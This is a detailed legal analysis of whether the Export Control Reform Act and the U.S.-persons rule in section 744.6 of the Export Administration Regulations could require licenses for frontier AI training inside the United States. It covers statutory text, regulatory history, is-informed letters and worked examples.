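# Controls on U.S. persons' activities under the Export Control Reform Act, and whether they could limit AI training inside the United States

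## Export control law and where controls on people's activities fit

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main legal basis for U.S. controls on exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, which have civilian uses as well as military, terrorist or law-enforcement ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most of these rules cover items that leave the country or that foreign parties obtain. A smaller set covers people's activities, requiring U.S. persons to get a license before they help certain weapons programs or foreign military-intelligence services, even if they ship nothing.

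That smaller branch bears on AI because of a gap in federal law. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) searched existing statutes for a power to license the building of the most capable AI models. They concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, but counted the EAR among the more promising existing tools. They noted that BIS had so far used the EAR mainly to restrict exports of AI hardware, but could in theory also use them to license the creation of models.

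Creating such a model requires a frontier training run, in which a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI processes a very large body of text and other data on thousands of specialized chips in data centers, usually for weeks or months. The chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called model weights, to improve its predictions. The company ends up with a file of these weights that it can copy or send anywhere, and that anyone with enough chips can run.

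Export law treats AI chips, model weights and training differently. The chips are goods that someone has to ship, and the weights that training produces are data that someone can transmit. Training itself is work that people can do entirely in one place, without sending anything to anyone.

### How an item control works

ECRA is one of several export control statutes. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) lists it beside the Arms Export Control Act, which governs weapons, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. ECRA covers the wide range of commercial products that a foreign army could also use.

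The usual tool is an item control, which requires a license to export, reexport or transfer a particular item. An "item" is a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734 of the EAR, makes all items in the United States and all U.S.-origin items anywhere in the world "subject to the EAR", with some exclusions. An office chair in Ohio, for example, is subject to the EAR. But BIS warns in the same part that being subject to the EAR is not the same as requiring a license, and an item may never require one.

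Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its recipient (the end user) and its end use. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of more than 3,000 items in ten categories. An item that matches no entry is labeled EAR99 and usually needs no license. Many entries require a license only for some countries. BIS also publishes an Entity List of companies and individuals to whom exports need a license. In December 2022, as Bullock and colleagues recount, it added a number of Chinese AI-chip companies with ties to China's military. Even an unlisted item needs a license if the exporter knows that it will go into, say, a missile program. When a license is required, the exporter must apply to BIS, which starts from a presumption of denial in the most sensitive cases.

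Two exclusions from the EAR matter for AI. The first generally covers software and technology published without restrictions on further distribution, including most models whose weights anyone may download. The second generally covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A company loses the second exclusion if it decides to keep its results proprietary, and the leading U.S. developers keep the weights of their best models proprietary.

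In January 2025 BIS created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created the entry, but the EAR as published in August 2026 still refer to it. Listing the weights would not by itself create a license requirement, because the weights would also have to move in a way the EAR cover, such as by export.

### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

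In section 4801 of title 50, the first section of the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, Congress defined the three kinds of movement that export controls cover.

An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, such as emailing a file to Singapore. The term also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Foreign persons are, roughly, people who are not U.S. citizens, permanent residents or refugees with protected status, and companies that are neither incorporated nor organized to do business in the country. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to these terms, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples of a release. The EAR treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency,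 so an engineer in San Francisco who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa has exported it to China. BIS does not count releasing object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs, as a deemed export.

A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States. For example, a Dutch firm that sends American equipment on to Vietnam is reexporting it.

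The Act defines the third term, in-country transfer, as a change in an item's end use or end user "within the same foreign country", and BIS repeats those words in section 734.16 of the EAR. A German hospital that sells its American-made scanner to a German arms manufacturer makes an in-country transfer, but the term does not cover the same sale within the United States.

Suppose a company trains a model in Texas and gives the weights to a second company in Ohio, where only U.S. citizens will see them. The weights stay in the United States, no foreign person receives them, and nothing changes hands in a foreign country, so the handover is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. An item control therefore cannot require a license for it, even if the model is very dangerous and BIS has explicitly listed its weights. A company that trains a model and keeps it is even further from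 meeting these definitions, because it gives the weights to no one.

The introduction to part 744 of the EAR, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, describes the item-based rules on dangerous end uses as prohibitions on "exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)". Congress named the same three movements in the Act's statement of policy. "Transfer (in-country)" is narrower than the bare word "transfer", which in part 772, the Bureau's *Definitions of Terms*, covers a shipment, transmission or release "either within the United States or outside the United States". That broader definition imposes no requirement unless an operative rule uses the word.

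The statute that ECRA replaced defined "export" somewhat more broadly on this point. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, as printed in the U.S. Code (2014), the term included a transfer to any person, inside or outside the United States, if the person making the transfer knew or intended that the goods would go on to an unauthorized recipient. Congress left that part out of the 2018 definition. Even the old definition would not have covered a sale between two Americans who meant to keep the goods where they were.

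Of the controls on items, the deemed-export rule comes closest to limiting AI training inside the United States. Frontier developers employ many foreign nationals, and a strict control on training technology could require a company to get licenses for some of its own staff. That would be a burden, but the control would still only restrict who may see the technology. A developer with enough citizens and permanent residents could comply by reassigning people and continue the same training run.

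### The control on U.S. persons

One part of the EAR applies even when nothing is exported. In the Act's statement of policy, Congress wrote that national security requires the government to control both the movement of items and "specific activities of United States persons, wherever located." BIS controls these activities mainly through section 744.6 of the EAR (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*). Under this section's rule, the U.S.-persons control, a U.S. person needs a license to "support" certain activities connected with nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or with the military-intelligence bodies of listed countries.

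Support includes ordinary services and employment, as well as dealings in items that are not subject to the EAR. Suppose an American welder living abroad takes a job at a missile factory in one of the listed countries, and the factory uses no American parts, software or know-how. Item controls would not apply, but section 744.6 requires her to have a license for the job itself if she knows that her work may assist the missile program.

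For these controls, section 772.1 defines a "U.S. person" as any individual who is a U.S. citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, wherever they live; any company or other legal entity organized under U.S. law, including its foreign branches; and "any person in the United States", regardless of nationality or length of stay. A Chinese graduate student in Boston is therefore a U.S. person under section 744.6 and needs a license before supporting a listed program. She is also a foreign person under the deemed-export rule, so showing her controlled technology is an export to China.

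This definition of a U.S. person covers almost everyone involved in a training run in the United States, including the developer, its engineers of any nationality, the data center operator and the contractors who clean the data. So if the U.S.-persons control doesn't reach domestic training, it must be because the control doesn't cover what these people are doing.

### Is-informed letters

Exporters ordinarily work out for themselves whether they need a license, but for several of its controls, including the one on U.S. persons, BIS may notify a named company or individual that a given transaction or activity now requires one because of the risk it poses. Practitioners call this notice an is-informed letter. BIS can issue it without public notice or a comment period, which avoids the months that a general rule can take, and it can bind the recipient on the day it arrives. The Bureau of Industry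 and Security (2008) amended the EAR to make clear that once BIS has informed a party, that party may not proceed even with a shipment already in transit.

The best-known example is a letter about AI chips. On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia, the leading maker of processors for AI training, that it would now need a license to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. The requirement was "effective immediately", according to the company's securities filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. It also covered future Nvidia chips above a stated level of performance. TechTarget's *Nvidia now needs special license to export AI chips to China* cites the same filing for the government's reason, which was the risk that the chips would end up with a military end user or in a military end use. The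 law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *Trade Matters* (2022), identified section 744.21, the EAR's control on items for military end uses, as the basis for the letter and said that BIS rarely used such letters.

Commerce did not formally announce the restriction. The public learned of it on August 31, when Nvidia told investors that up to $400 million in sales was at risk, as McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*. AMD disclosed that the government had told it to stop sending its MI250 chip to China but had not restricted the less powerful MI100. BIS issued a general rule on advanced chips on October 7, about six weeks after the letter to Nvidia. The government has since notified companies individually again, with larger sums at stake. On April 9, 2025, it informed Nvidia that exports of another chip, the H20, to China needed a license, and Nvidia took a $4.5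 billion charge for that quarter on unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025).

The 2022 letter shows how quickly BIS can act against a single company, but it controlled items and did not apply inside the United States. Nvidia needed a license to send an A100 to Shanghai, but not to sell the same chip to a data center in Virginia, and the letter did not restrict what the buyer trained there.

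A letter under the U.S.-persons control would not inherently depend on a shipment. Section 744.6 allows BIS to inform a U.S. person that a license is required because an activity "could involve" support for one of the listed end uses or end users. On its face, this lets BIS write to a developer in California about the work its employees do at their desks. But the power is tied to that list, which does not mention training a general-purpose AI model by name. The narrow legal question is therefore whether the power can reach a U.S. developer that trains an AI model inside the United States for its own use, when no foreign customer or recipient is involved and nothing leaves the country.

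## What the Export Control Reform Act says about the activities of U.S. persons

Section 4812(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code covers both the movement of items and the activities of people. Under it, the president "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, whether by a U.S. person or a foreign person. The president must also control "the activities of United States persons, wherever located, relating to specific" things on a list of six. This second requirement does not mention exports or any other kind of movement, so BIS's power to regulate a U.S. person who ships nothing comes from the statute itself.

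### The six categories

Four of the six categories are weapons or plants for making their ingredients. Another is a kind of nuclear project, such as a reactor to propel a ship, and the last is a group of government bodies. Only two of the categories contain the word "foreign." Five of the six also appear in section 4813(d)(2), the list that determines when a U.S. person must have a license.

| Category in section 4812(a)(2) | Includes the word "foreign"? | Also in section 4813(d)(2)? |
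|---|---|---|
| (A) Nuclear explosive devices | No | Yes |
| (B) Missiles | No | Yes |
| (C) Chemical or biological weapons | No | Yes |
| (D) Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors | No | Yes |
| (E) Foreign maritime nuclear projects | Yes | Yes, if the project would pose a risk to U.S. national security or foreign policy |
| (F) Foreign military, security, or intelligence services | Yes | No |

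In category (F), "foreign" comes before three adjectives that all describe "services", so it is most naturally read as applying to all three. Working for the FBI therefore falls outside (F). But the word appears within (E) and (F), and nothing in the grammar extends it to the missiles in (B).

Read literally, the first four categories cover weapons held by anyone, including Americans. A technician who maintains nuclear missiles for the U.S. Air Force in Montana is a U.S. person whose activities relate to missiles, yet nobody thinks she needs a license from Commerce. One explanation is an exception in section 4813(d)(1), which removes the license requirement to the extent that a statute or regulation administered by another department authorizes the work. If so, the four categories do extend to weapons inside the United States, and Congress exempted only official weapons work. Another explanation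 is that "missiles" in an export control law means the missiles of foreign programs, and Congress saw no need to add the word "foreign."

Which explanation is correct matters for a private project in the United States that no department has authorized. Courts often presume that Congress acts deliberately when it uses a word in one paragraph and omits it from the next, which favors reading the four categories as broadly as they are written. The history of the wording favors the narrower reading.

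### "Specific", "wherever located" and "relating to"

Congress referred to "specific activities" of U.S. persons in its statement of policy, but in section 4812 "specific" describes the listed weapons, projects and services. On a strict reading, BIS must be able to identify what an activity relates to, such as a particular missile program or intelligence service. On a looser reading, "specific" merely introduces the list.

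The list in section 4812(a) is closed on either reading, because Congress did not write "such as" or "including". BIS therefore cannot add a seventh category, even if a new technology seems just as dangerous. Section 4813(d)(2) is less clear, because it says the items "include" the five categories, and lawyers often take that word to introduce examples. But a license requirement under section 4813(d) has to further section 4812(a), where the list is complete, so "include" is a weak basis for adding anything.

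"Wherever located" describes the U.S. person, not the weapon. Its main effect is to extend the controls to Americans abroad, such as a welder who takes a job at a foreign missile factory. It has no exception for people in the United States, so BIS can regulate them too. The phrase does not specify where the weapon must be or whose it must be.

"Relating to" is the broadest of the three phrases. An activity can relate to missiles without helping to build one, as when an American consultant trains a missile factory's accountants. Without a limit, the phrase would cover much of the economy, since even steelmaking and applied mathematics relate to missiles in some sense. The only word in the sentence that narrows it is "specific". For example, a university chemistry course relates to chemical weapons in general but hardly to specific ones.

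### The policy that the controls must carry out

Section 4812(a) requires the president to carry out the policy in the first ten paragraphs of section 4811. The eleventh paragraph, as printed in the U.S. Code, allows the government to use this authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in those ten. A workable reading is that a control must fit the policy as a whole, so that BIS cannot pursue one aim by disregarding the others. A literal reading would be impossible to satisfy, because no single control advances every objective, which include helping U.S. forces operate alongside NATO allies, strengthening the defense industry and keeping the lists of controlled items up to date.

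Much of that policy concerns other countries. The first paragraph, which is the most restrictive, permits export controls only to the extent necessary to restrict exports that would add significantly to "the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of U.S. security, or to restrict exports in order to significantly further U.S. foreign policy or fulfill international obligations. The purposes in paragraph (2) include carrying out foreign policy and keeping international agreements. Paragraphs (4) and (5) call for coordination with other governments, and paragraph (6) states that unilateral controls work less well when foreign suppliers offer the same items. Paragraph (10) concerns foreign investment and the release of critical technologies to foreign persons.

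Some passages have no foreign element. Paragraph (2) lists purposes for which Congress wanted both items and activities controlled. One is to limit the supply of items that someone could use to spread weapons of mass destruction, carry out terrorist attacks or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. Congress did not require the terrorist or the saboteur to be foreign. It also made no mention of other countries in the purpose of focusing controls on core technologies that could seriously threaten national security.

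Anyone defending a purely domestic control would rely on those passages but would also have to address paragraph (1). They might argue that a control on activities is not an "export control" at all, since Congress consistently distinguished activities from the movement of items. But paragraph (11) governs every use of the authority, including the power over activities, so the control would still have to further the aims of paragraph (1), which all concern restricting exports.

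Paragraph (3) adds an economic condition by requiring the government to keep evaluating how its controls affect U.S. leadership in science and technology, and to apply that evaluation when it imposes controls under sections 4812 and 4813. *AI Export Controls*, a law-review note (Cremean 2025), argues that the first three paragraphs put economic considerations beside military ones, and that these considerations restrain the government's power under the Act. Congress made no exception for controls on activities, so BIS would have to consider the harm to American AI before it restricted an American developer, though Congress did not specify how much harm would be too much.

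### Licenses, notices and denials

Section 4813(d) turns the general power into a license requirement for five listed categories of items. The president must require U.S. persons to get a Commerce license to move these items, even ones that the Act does not otherwise control, such as a missile built abroad from foreign parts. The president must also require a license for any other activity that "may support" services relating to a listed item, or work on it at any of ten stages, from design and development to repair and refurbishing.

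"May support" is a low bar. The government does not have to show that anyone built the weapon or that the help made a difference. The subsection also doesn't mention knowledge, so on its text alone an American could need a license for work that she had no idea might help a missile program. BIS's regulation, however, generally requires knowledge unless BIS has notified the person. The activity must also be one that may support something on the list. Work on a general-purpose tool, such as software that simulates chemical reactions, is covered only if it may support one of the listed weapons, plants or projects.

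Section 4813(e) is the statutory basis for is-informed letters to U.S. persons. It lets Commerce tell them, individually or by amending a regulation, that they need a license for "any activity" that involves the types of "movement, service, or support described in subsection (d)". That condition limits the power to the same five categories. BIS's own regulation is slightly broader because it covers an activity that "could involve" listed support. The difference is probably small in practice, since "may support" already covers possible support. The statute also requires a person who receives no letter to comply with the general rules.

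The five do not include foreign military, security and intelligence services, probably because section 4813(d) concerns items that people design, install and overhaul, and those terms do not fit an intelligence service. The omission weakens the power to inform because, on a plain reading, Commerce cannot use section 4813(e) to notify a U.S. person whose only listed connection is with a foreign intelligence service. Section 4813(a)(15) contains another power to give notice, but only of a license "required to export".

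For a letter about such a service, BIS would have to rely on section 4812(b)(2), the general command to regulate activities in all six categories, and on its power to take other necessary action. It could also point to the word "types" in section 4813(e) and argue that an American who services a spy agency's computers is giving the same type of help that section 4813(d) describes, but to a different beneficiary. That reading is strained, because section 4813(d) describes help with listed items. BIS's regulation nevertheless provides for notices about military-intelligence end users. The statute would more clearly support a letter to an AI company about biological weapons than one about a foreign spy agency.

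Section 4813(f) requires Commerce to deny a license if the activity "would make a material contribution" to an item on the list of five. An activity that may support a missile program, but would not contribute materially to a missile, still needs a license, which Commerce may grant or refuse. Congress did not define "material". Section 4813 also sets no denial standard for activities that relate only to foreign military, security or intelligence services, so BIS can choose its own.

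### The necessary-action clause

The last of the sixteen duties listed in section 4813 has the section's broadest wording. Paragraph (a)(16) requires Commerce to take any other action that "is necessary to carry out this subchapter" and that no other law prohibits. The other fifteen duties mostly concern running a licensing system, such as keeping lists, monitoring shipments, and appointing advisory committees. Read alongside them, paragraph (a)(16) seems to give Commerce the means to use powers that Congress granted elsewhere in the Act.

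Some lawyers have suggested that it might do more. Before December 2022, the last category on the list covered only military intelligence. Akin Gump's *BIS Has New Authorities to Impose Controls over Activities of US Persons* (2023), an analysis by a law firm with a large export practice, says in a footnote that BIS "arguably" could have used the necessary-action clause during that period to control Americans' help for other foreign security and intelligence services. The firm did not know why BIS had not done so when it wrote its military-intelligence rule in January 2021.

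Congress's later amendment of the list counts against that suggestion. In a press release that Akin Gump quotes, the sponsors described the existing law as letting the president block Americans from serving a foreign military intelligence agency but not a civilian intelligence or police body. If BIS could already have added those bodies by calling the step necessary, the amendment would have accomplished little. This is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes amend a statute only to remove doubt, and a press release is weak evidence of what a statute means. The Act's structure is better evidence, because the six categories Congress wrote out with some care would limit nothing if a clause about necessary action let BIS add a seventh.

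### From emergency orders to a permanent statute

The government's power to control U.S. persons' activities is older than the Act. In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush declared a national emergency over chemical and biological weapons in Executive Order 12735 and directed controls on services as well as on goods and technology. A month later, his press secretary, Fitzwater (1990), announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. Existing controls did not require a license for every export that might help a missile or chemical weapons program, and they did not penalize Americans who helped in other ways. The initiative was meant to close these gaps through measures including worldwide controls on 50 chemicals, wider licensing of exports, and civil and criminal penalties for U.S. citizens who knowingly took part in spreading missile technology and chemical weapons. Similar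 penalties already applied to nuclear and biological weapons.

Officials had Iraq in mind when the government issued the new regulations in March 1991, just after the Gulf War. The White House (1991) cited Saddam Hussein's use of chemical weapons on his own citizens and of Scud missiles on civilians. It said the control on people applies when they know, or the government tells them, that their efforts will assist "a foreign missile or chemical or biological weapon program". Bush (1991) explained in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* that the control on people was still a proposal in June. The proposal would also require a license to take part in designing, building or exporting a whole plant for chemical weapons precursors, which is where category (D) comes from.

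These controls relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which a president may use only against a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. President Clinton extended them through further emergency orders. The first, *Executive Order 12868* (1993), also cited the Export Administration Act, the peacetime export statute, but *Executive Order 12930* (September 1994) relied on emergency powers without citing that act. In *Executive Order 12938* (1994), Clinton replaced the 1990 and September 1994 orders, declared a single emergency covering nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told Commerce to continue regulating U.S. persons' activities.

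Clinton regarded the emergency order on U.S. persons' participation in weapons proliferation as temporary. In his *Message to the Congress on Measures To Restrict the Participation* (1994), he said he intended to consider proposing legislation to provide "standing authority" for the controls, after which he would end the order. He defined the order's scope by country, covering those already on Commerce's nonproliferation lists and others that might become a concern because of their own weapons work or because goods might pass through them.

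The next change was mainly organizational. Commerce restructured the whole EAR in March 1996, according to *Revisions and Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997), published by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS). The U.S.-persons control has been in section 744.6 ever since. A version of the EAR's *Part 744* from about 2001 has a paragraph headed "Other activities unrelated to exports". It required a U.S. person to get a license for any contract, service or employment that she knew would "directly assist" work on missiles or chemical or biological weapons "in or by" a country on Commerce's lists. A separate rule restricted technology for any "foreign maritime nuclear propulsion project".

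These old rules probably explain why Congress used "foreign" unevenly. Commerce had limited the weapons rules to foreign programs by listing countries, and had limited the maritime rule by using the word "foreign". In 2018 Congress kept that word but left out the lists of countries, so the weapons categories lost their foreign limit, perhaps by accident. But the same version of the rules already let Commerce inform U.S. persons that they needed a license for activities that could involve the listed kinds of support "anywhere in the world", which on its face includes the United States. A judge who looks only at the words Congress enacted may also give the old regulations little weight.

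The Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, and presidents then kept the EAR in force through emergency orders, according to *Rep. Ed Royce Introduces New Export Control Reform Legislation*, an alert on the reform bill by the law firm Wiley. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the controls a permanent basis in statute, so the power over U.S. persons no longer depends on an emergency with a foreign source. According to Akin Gump, Congress carried over the four existing weapons categories and added foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services. Congress wrote that the president "shall" control all six, but as of January 2023 BIS had not written a U.S.-persons rule for the maritime category.

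Some members of Congress soon found the last category too narrow. The original bill had covered foreign "intelligence services", but the enacted version covered only "military intelligence services", a change that Akin Gump could not explain. A press release from the sponsors of an amendment to widen the category, which the firm quotes, cited a case that Reuters uncovered in 2019. The United Arab Emirates had recruited over a dozen veterans of U.S. intelligence as hackers, and their targets included journalists, dissidents and Americans. Representative Tom Malinowski and Senator Ron Wyden wanted the government to be able to stop such work even when the employer was a civilian agency. According to *Congress Passes Representative Malinowski's Provision to Keep American Technology*, from Malinowski's office, the amendment had been part of four other legislative efforts before it passed in December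 2022 within the annual defense authorization act.

According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress made the change by inserting ", security, or" before "intelligence", so that "military intelligence" became "military, security, or intelligence". The category, previously limited to military intelligence, now covers foreign armed forces generally, police and other security bodies, and civilian intelligence agencies. Malinowski and Wyden called the change the largest expansion of presidential export control authority in several years. The aims its sponsors gave all concerned foreign governments, including China's system of mass surveillance.

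The amendment did not by itself require anyone to get a license. As Akin Gump pointed out, BIS first has to amend section 744.6 and decide which countries' services to cover.

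## What counts as "support" under Commerce's rule

BIS used the Act's general power over U.S. persons to impose specific duties in section 744.6 of the EAR. Under paragraph (b), U.S. persons need a license to "support" any of five end uses or end users. The table lists all five as they appeared in the eCFR in August 2026.

| What a U.S. person may not support without a license | Countries covered |
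|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Any country not on the list in supplement no. 3 to part 744 |
| Missiles | Countries in Group D:4 (missile concerns) or Group E:2 (unilateral U.S. embargo) |
| Chemical or biological weapons | "any country or destination worldwide" |
| Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors | Countries outside Group A:3 (the Australia Group) |
| Military-intelligence end uses and end users | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela |

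The four weapons prohibitions apply to work "in or by" the countries they cover. They therefore cover support for Iran's missile program even if its engineers do some of their work in a country outside the two groups.

The missile countries are not all U.S. adversaries. *Don't Forget Expansion Under U.S. Export Controls of Restrictions on U.S. Persons* (2021), a summary of the rule by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, includes Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in its list alongside China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security changes the country groups from time to time, and the Emirates no longer appear anywhere in Group D in its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which sets out the groups.

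A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. The Bureau of Industry and Security names some of them, such as the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, but for the ten countries in the table, organizations it does not name can also qualify. A military-intelligence end use is work on military equipment, such as producing or repairing it, that is meant to support one of these organizations.

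Because of its country limits, most of the section does not apply to weapons work inside the United States. The United States is not in Group D:4 or E:2, so the missile prohibition does not cover American missiles. The United States belongs to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological materials, so the prohibition on chemical precursor plants does not cover plants in the United States.

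The nuclear prohibition, by contrast, exempts the 22 countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists in supplement no. 3, which include Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States. Read literally, it therefore covers nuclear explosive devices in the United States. The omission is probably a drafting accident. BIS wrote the list for section 744.2, which controls exports, and borrowed it for section 744.6 in 2021. It had little reason to exempt the United States as a destination in an export control. For the remaining prohibition, on chemical and biological weapons, the question is whether "worldwide" includes the United States.

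### Four kinds of support

Three of the four kinds of support concern goods, software or technology: sending an item from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and facilitating either of these. They apply only to items not subject to the EAR, such as a Swiss machine tool with no American parts or technology, because other sections of part 744 already control items that are subject to it. An American broker in Dubai who arranges for the machine tool to go to a Syrian chemical weapons plant is facilitating a shipment, even if he never handles the tool.

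The fourth kind of support does not require an item. It covers performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of the listed end uses or end users. BIS's examples include buying, storing, servicing, financing, transporting and conducting negotiations. Most of these fit a trader in goods better than a scientist or a programmer, because BIS took them from the part of the Act that lists unlawful dealings in exported items. But the definition introduces them with "including, but not limited to", so a person who writes software for a weapons program is not exempt just because the list leaves out programming.

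"Assist or benefit" is also broader than "assist". A loan to a missile factory benefits the factory, even if the lender doesn't help build missiles in the ordinary sense. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner gives a similar example: a U.S. person needs a license to finance a military-intelligence body in China, whether or not any American goods are involved.

### What BIS changed in January 2021

Much of this breadth comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), which took effect that March. It replaced the "directly assist" test for services and employment, which was still in the Bureau's *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* around 2011. A caterer at a missile factory could have argued under the old test that serving lunch was not direct assistance, but would now have to argue that it did not benefit the factory, which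 is much harder.

Section 744.6 defines "support" to include services that a person knows "may assist or benefit" a listed end use. In its explanation of the 2021 rule, BIS described the new test as whether a person knows that an activity "will support" such a use, which sounds harder to meet. A defendant might try to rely on that wording, but the argument is weak because the explanation, unlike the definition, is not part of the regulation.

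BIS also fixed a technical problem with the word "use". The old rule covered the "use" of a weapon, and the EAR defined "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Because of the "and", this part of the rule applied only if an end use involved all six, so someone who only repaired missiles could have escaped it. BIS replaced the word with a list of the six activities, any one of which is now enough.

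The other main change was to prohibit support for military intelligence. The ban initially covered China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in Groups E:1 and E:2, and BIS later added Burma, Cambodia and Belarus. Because section 4813(d)(2) of the Act omits foreign military intelligence services, BIS relied partly on the necessary-action clause.

In this example, BIS did use that clause to support a license requirement, but it was carrying out a command that Congress had already given in section 4812, not adding a category that Congress had left out.

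### Knowledge and notices

Each kind of support under paragraph (b) requires that the U.S. person have knowledge, but she does not have to be certain. The EAR's definition of knowledge, which NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog quotes, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. The government can infer that awareness from evidence that she consciously disregarded facts she knew. According to the blog, the standard targets willful blindness, and the same wording has been in the main U.S. law against foreign bribery since 1988 and in the EAR since 1996.

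For the fourth kind of support, this definition combines with the word "may". An American who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that her work will help a foreign missile program does not know that it *will* help, but she arguably knows that it *may*, which is what the rule requires. Taken to an extreme, this reading would require a license to teach chemistry, since any student might someday make a weapon. A more sensible reading requires her to know of a real connection to a particular program or organization, which also fits the Act's reference to "specific" weapons and services.

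Companies have some reason to expect BIS to rely more on the high-probability standard for knowledge. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (July 2025) reported the view of Huneke, who co-hosts a podcast on trade compliance. He thought BIS had emphasized the full definition of knowledge in a recent penalty against the company Alpha and Omega to prepare for a case based on that standard. He also warned that the standard "isn't scientific", so companies should be ready to defend the checks they made. He was predicting a change in enforcement, and the definition itself had not changed.

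BIS can send an is-informed letter under paragraph (c)(1) if a person's activity "could involve" listed support. It does not have to show that the person knew about the connection or that the support is likely. The standard for a similar letter about exports to military intelligence is higher on its face, since section 744.22 requires an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military-intelligence end use or end user.

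The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give notice orally, but BIS must follow up in writing within two working days. BIS can also notify all U.S. persons at once in the Federal Register, as it did in 2022 for Americans supporting Chinese chip factories. A notice lowers the level of proof BIS needs but does not create a sixth prohibition.

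### Activities that other agencies regulate

Under paragraph (a), section 744.6 applies only where no other federal department already requires a license or has a general prohibition. The Department of Energy regulates help for foreign nuclear energy programs, and the Treasury Department administers economic sanctions. The State Department regulates arms exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also cover "defense services", such as training foreign troops or helping a foreign person with a weapon.

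This removes much of the conduct one might expect the U.S.-persons control to cover. An American who helps a foreign government design a missile's guidance system is providing a defense service, so she ordinarily needs a license from State rather than BIS. The control is most useful for help further from the weapon, such as financing, logistics and work on ordinary civilian equipment.

BIS's exemption is also somewhat broader than the one Congress wrote. The Act removes the Commerce requirement to the extent that another department's law *authorizes* the activity, while BIS's rule requires only that another department *regulate* it. So if the guidance engineer works without State's authorization, she violates State's rules but not section 744.6. A BIS license, however, gives no protection against other laws, including criminal ones.

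### Two examples

Suppose an American financial consultant in Virginia advises a missile factory in a Group D:4 country on borrowing money for a new assembly hall. Treasury sanctions do not cover the factory, and she sends it no goods, software or technology. Her service still counts as support, and she needs a license, because she knows that the factory makes missiles and that the loan may help it make more.

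Before 2021 she could have argued that financial advice did not "directly" assist production. If she advised on engine design instead, she would probably need the State Department's permission, and paragraph (a) would then exclude her from the BIS rule.

Suppose an American engineer works for a Japanese company that makes cooling systems for server rooms, using no American parts or technology. The company sends him to Phnom Penh to repair one at Cambodia's General Department of Research and Intelligence, which BIS names as a military-intelligence end user. He needs a license because the repair benefits the organization, even though the equipment is not subject to the EAR and has no obvious military character. A Japanese colleague would not need one for the same repair, because section 744.6 applies only to U.S. persons.

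The engineer may know less than this. His work order might name only a trading company, give an army compound as the address, and include an instruction not to ask who uses the building. He would have no positive knowledge of the customer, but BIS could argue that he consciously disregarded facts pointing to a military-intelligence body. If the evidence were too weak to support that argument, BIS could still send him a letter requiring a license from then on.

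### Licenses and penalties

Under the rule, as under the Act, BIS must deny a license for support that would make a "material contribution" to any of the four weapons-related end uses. The consultant's loan might well meet that test if it would double the factory's output. Advice on the factory's pension plan probably would not, but the adviser must still apply for a license.

BIS chose a presumption of denial for military intelligence, so the engineer's application would probably fail unless he gave BIS a strong reason to approve it. The rule has an exception for U.S. government employees and contractors who support a foreign military-intelligence body as part of an authorized government program, but no license exceptions apply to the four weapons prohibitions.

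BIS estimated that the 2021 rule, including its new controls on exports to military intelligence, would add no more than 40 license applications a year, so it evidently did not have in mind a licensing system for a whole industry.

The maximum civil penalty per violation is $374,474, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. The dollar figure normally rises with inflation every year, but the White House budget office canceled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding left it without price data for October 2025, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* confirms that the cancellation includes Commerce's export control penalties.

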